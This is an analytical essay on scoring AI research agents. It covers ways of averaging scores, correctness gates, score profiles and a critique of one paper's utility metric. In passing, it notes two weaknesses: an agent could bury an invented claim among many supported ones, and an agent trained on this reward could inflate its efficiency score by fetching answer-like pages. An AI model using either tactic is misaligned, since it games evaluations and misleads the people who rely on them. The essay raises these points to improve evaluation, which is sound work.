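Information gain is also a doubtful measure. The reference answer to the bridge question is "42", and a page about the number 42 bus could easily be closer to that than the museum biography. A page that rules out a false lead may bring no gain, even though it makes success more likely. Efficiency and recovery both depend on information gain, so efficiency does not measure step value, and recovery has the same weakness.

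The correctness gate, A, stops an agent from earning credit for a tidy run that ends in a wrong answer. It also gives zero to the agent that reads a misprinted birth year and answers 33, however well it worked. On the 50 hardest TRACE tasks, where agents succeed at most 4% of the time, nearly every run would have a utility of zero, so the score would barely distinguish those runs.

*Willful Disobedience* uses a softer rule. It takes a weighted average of its checks and caps the result at the lowest score on any critical check. If two critical checks with weight 3 score 0.9 and 0.3, and two others with weight 2 score 0.9 each, the average is 0.72 and the final score is 0.3. A serious failure limits the score, but a partial failure still ranks above a complete one.

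### Geometric and arithmetic means

Chen and colleagues chose geometric means so that one severe weakness would lower the score sharply. Suppose an answer makes five claims with entailment probabilities of 0.95, 0.96, 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99. Both the arithmetic and the geometric mean are 0.97. If the agent then adds an invented claim with a probability of 0.01, the arithmetic mean falls to 0.81 and the geometric mean to 0.45.

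They also prove a general version of this. If a part has score x and weight w, a small change in x changes the arithmetic mean at the rate w and the geometric mean M at the rate w × M/x. The second rate grows without limit as x approaches zero, so tiny differences between very low scores can change the result substantially. If the invented claim had a probability of 0.001, the geometric mean would be 0.31, although both probabilities mean that the evidence gives the claim essentially no support. *VAHBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that make long videos, limits the effect by raising every score below a small floor to that floor.

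The geometric mean penalizes an invented claim less in a longer report. If 49 claims score 0.97 and the same invented claim scores 0.01, the mean is still 0.89. An agent could therefore hide an invention among dozens of safe, well-supported statements.

TRACE also weakens the penalty by taking an arithmetic average of grounding and recovery. If the bridge run's grounding fell to zero, its quality would still be 0.45, and its utility would fall only from 0.60 to 0.42. Chen and colleagues justify the formula by saying that an efficient run with an ungrounded answer is a critical failure, but such a run would keep about 70% of its utility.

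*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) places the common ways of averaging on one scale, by how much they let strengths offset weaknesses. The table applies them to two sets of scores from *VAHBench*. The harmonic mean is the number of scores divided by the sum of their reciprocals.

| Rule | Scores of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6 | Scores of 1, 0.75 and 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.60 | 0.60 |
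| Geometric mean | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.60 | 0.13 |
| Minimum | 0.60 | 0.05 |

Stricter rules for combining scores let a few bad results dominate. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) examines a benchmark that takes the harmonic mean of speedups over 498 programming tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 scored almost zero on one task, and that task carried 33.6% of the weight in its overall score. In every submission examined, the ten worst tasks carried more than half the weight, so a small difference between two agents' scores may reflect a handful of failures.

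*AdaRubric* (Ding, 2026) offers some direct evidence on which rule matches human judgement. A model rated each step of an agent's run on several qualities chosen for the task, and Ding compared the resulting scores with expert rankings. Averaged over three benchmarks, the correlation was 0.72 when Ding combined the steps with a weighted arithmetic mean and 0.74 with a geometric mean, a difference about the size of the margin of error. Adding a minimum score for each quality raised the correlation to 0.77. It is unclear why, because using a minimum to accept or reject runs doesn't by itself change their scores.

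The minimums helped more when Ding used the scores to choose training examples. On WebArena, a small model trained on runs chosen with the arithmetic mean completed 24.3% of tasks, compared with 25.1% for the geometric mean and 27.8% for the minimums. One of Ding's examples shows why. A run with 5 out of 5 for searching, 5 for extracting information and 1 for reasoning has a weighted average of 3.8, so it passes a cutoff of 3.5 despite its poor reasoning.

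Ding claims to prove that no single cutoff can prevent this, but a high enough cutoff can. With three equally weighted qualities, a cutoff of 4.5 would exclude any run that scored below 3.5 on one of them, though it would also exclude a run that scored 4 on all three, which most developers would want to keep.

### How the utility re-ranks agents

Chen and colleagues use the utility to argue that pass rates create a "high-score illusion". The table shows their results for five open agents on 500 tasks. The last column is a further calculation that multiplies the utility by the pass rate.

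| Agent | Pass rate | Efficiency | Grounding | Recovery | Utility | Utility × pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 65.8% | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.43 |
| WebSailor-V2 | 62.5% | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| AgentFounder | 60.1% | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.49 |
| ReSum-GRPO | 58.8% | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| GLM-4.5 | 55.2% | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.34 |

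DeepSeek has the highest pass rate but ranks fourth on utility, while AgentFounder ranks third on pass rate and first on utility. Going by the formula, about four fifths of the utility gap between them comes from efficiency, the part that depends on the unstated action costs.

The reported utilities can't be averages over all 500 tasks. A failed task has a utility of zero, and cognitive quality is at most 1 because grounding and recovery are. If AgentFounder solved 60.1% of the tasks and its efficiency averaged 0.88, its average utility could not exceed √(0.601 × 0.88), or about 0.73, and could reach that only if its efficiency were zero on every failed task. Its reported utility is 0.81, so Chen and colleagues either averaged over solved tasks only or computed utility in another way.

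If scores were averaged only over solved tasks, the gate would no longer lower an agent's score for wrong answers. An agent that solved only the easy tasks would also have an advantage, since easy tasks usually take fewer actions. DeepSeek solved the most tasks, so its average may include harder ones. Comparing two agents only on tasks that both solved would remove this advantage. Multiplying each average by the agent's pass rate counts failed tasks as zeros again. AgentFounder then no longer leads WebSailor-V2, and DeepSeek still comes fourth.

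The recovery scores are also hard to reconcile with their formula. An agent needs at least one step to recover, so a run with a trap can score at most exp(−0.1), or 0.905. OpenAI's and Google's research agents averaged 0.92 and 0.93, which is possible only if runs without a trap count as 1. Only 20% of the tasks contain traps, so every agent should then average at least 0.80, but four of the nine score less. The high and low scores could both be right if agents also met misleading pages that nobody had planted, but Chen and colleagues don't describe how they would have identified these.

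A separate test on 100 tasks with traps gives little reason to trust the recovery score. An agent with a recovery score of 0.81 passed 62.5% of the ordinary tasks and 41.3% of those with traps, while an agent with a score of 0.65 passed 58.8% and 38.1%. Chen and colleagues call the first agent robust and the second brittle, but for both agents the pass rate on tasks with traps was about 65% of the rate on ordinary tasks.

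Recovery and grounding scores also rank the nine agents in the same order, apart from one tie, so using both adds almost nothing to the ranking from one alone. Either the two qualities go together in these agents, or both scores reflect something more general, such as the strength of the underlying model.

Some of Chen and colleagues' pass rates on public benchmarks appear to come from earlier papers. They describe running every agent in one framework with at most 60 tool calls, but their results for WebSailor-V2 on BrowseComp and GAIA (35.3% and 74.1%) are identical to those in *WebSailor-V2* (2025), where the agent could take up to 100 turns. They give AgentFounder 31.5% on BrowseComp, whereas *Scaling Agents via Continual Pre-training* (2025) reports 39.9% on BrowseComp and 31.5% on a different benchmark, Humanity's Last Exam. Their BrowseComp result for ReSum-GRPO, 33.3%, matches the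 one that Wu, Li and colleagues report in *ReSum* (2025) for the Chinese version of the benchmark, while the English result was 18.3%.

With the original papers' figures, AgentFounder leads the four open agents in this BrowseComp comparison on both pass rate and utility, so the top of the ranking shows no high-score illusion. These errors don't directly affect the 500-task results, but they are a reason to want an independent replication. Chen and colleagues also don't compare the utility with expert judgements of the same runs, so where its ranking differs from the pass rate's, it isn't necessarily better.

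### One number or a profile

An alternative to a combined score is a profile that lists each score separately. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures an agent's reliability with twelve metrics in four groups: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. It averages the first three groups into an overall score but treats safety as a hard constraint, because an average would hide rare disasters. Suppose an agent scores 0.80 on each of the first three groups and causes maximum harm on 1% of tasks. Its safety score is 1 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.99, and including it would raise the average from 0.80 to about 0.85.

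Some scores also measure different things, so their average has no clear meaning. *DeliverBench* (2026), which tests agents on eleven multi-stage professional projects, reports a process score for the work at each stage and a final score for the delivered package. The two scores cover different versions of the files and different requirements. An agent that fixes its early mistakes before delivery can have a low process score and a high final score, and its average could match that of an agent that was mediocre throughout.

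A profile of separate scores also has drawbacks. Readers can pick the scores that favour the agent they prefer, and they often can't rank two agents without deciding how to weight the scores. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) reports eight dimensions separately and allows a weighted total only if the evaluator declares and justifies the weights before scoring. *Position* (2026) likewise calls for evaluators to state how they combine scores, and recommends using the lowest score by default for safety-critical uses. If evaluators publish the separate scores beside the total, as Flynt does for GroundEval, readers can apply their own weights.

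The weights matter more when agents' scores are close. *FinTrace* (2026) averages nine measures of how well 13 models use financial tools. Leaving out any one measure changed the order of at most one of the 78 pairs of models. In a much larger ranking of language models, based on six benchmarks, *BenchScope* (2026) found that moderate changes to the weights changed the leader 19% of the time. Removing one benchmark that largely duplicated another dropped the leader to fourth place, although the ranking as a whole barely changed. A combined score can therefore reliably separate strong models from weak ones even when it is a poor way to choose between the top two.

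A single number is most clearly useful for training, which requires ranking runs to determine which to reinforce. Chen and colleagues suggest using their utility as a reward, but this would be risky in its present form, because an agent could raise its efficiency score by fetching pages that resemble likely answers, whether or not they contain evidence. A developer deciding what to fix needs the profile, since a utility of 0.65 could come from wasted searches or from unsupported claims.

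A buyer can compare agents without arbitrary weights by counting the runs that meet several requirements at once. Nam and colleagues' grounded success rate works this way, and a rate of 48.6% is easier to interpret than a utility of 0.81. When only averages are available, the buyer can set a minimum for each quality that matters and rank the remaining agents by pass rate. Among the five open agents in the table, a minimum grounding score of 0.92 leaves WebSailor-V2 and AgentFounder, and WebSailor-V2 has the higher pass rate. Lowering the minimum to 0.90 admits DeepSeek, which then ranks first. AgentFounder, which has the highest utility, ranks first only if the buyer requires a grounding score above 0.92.
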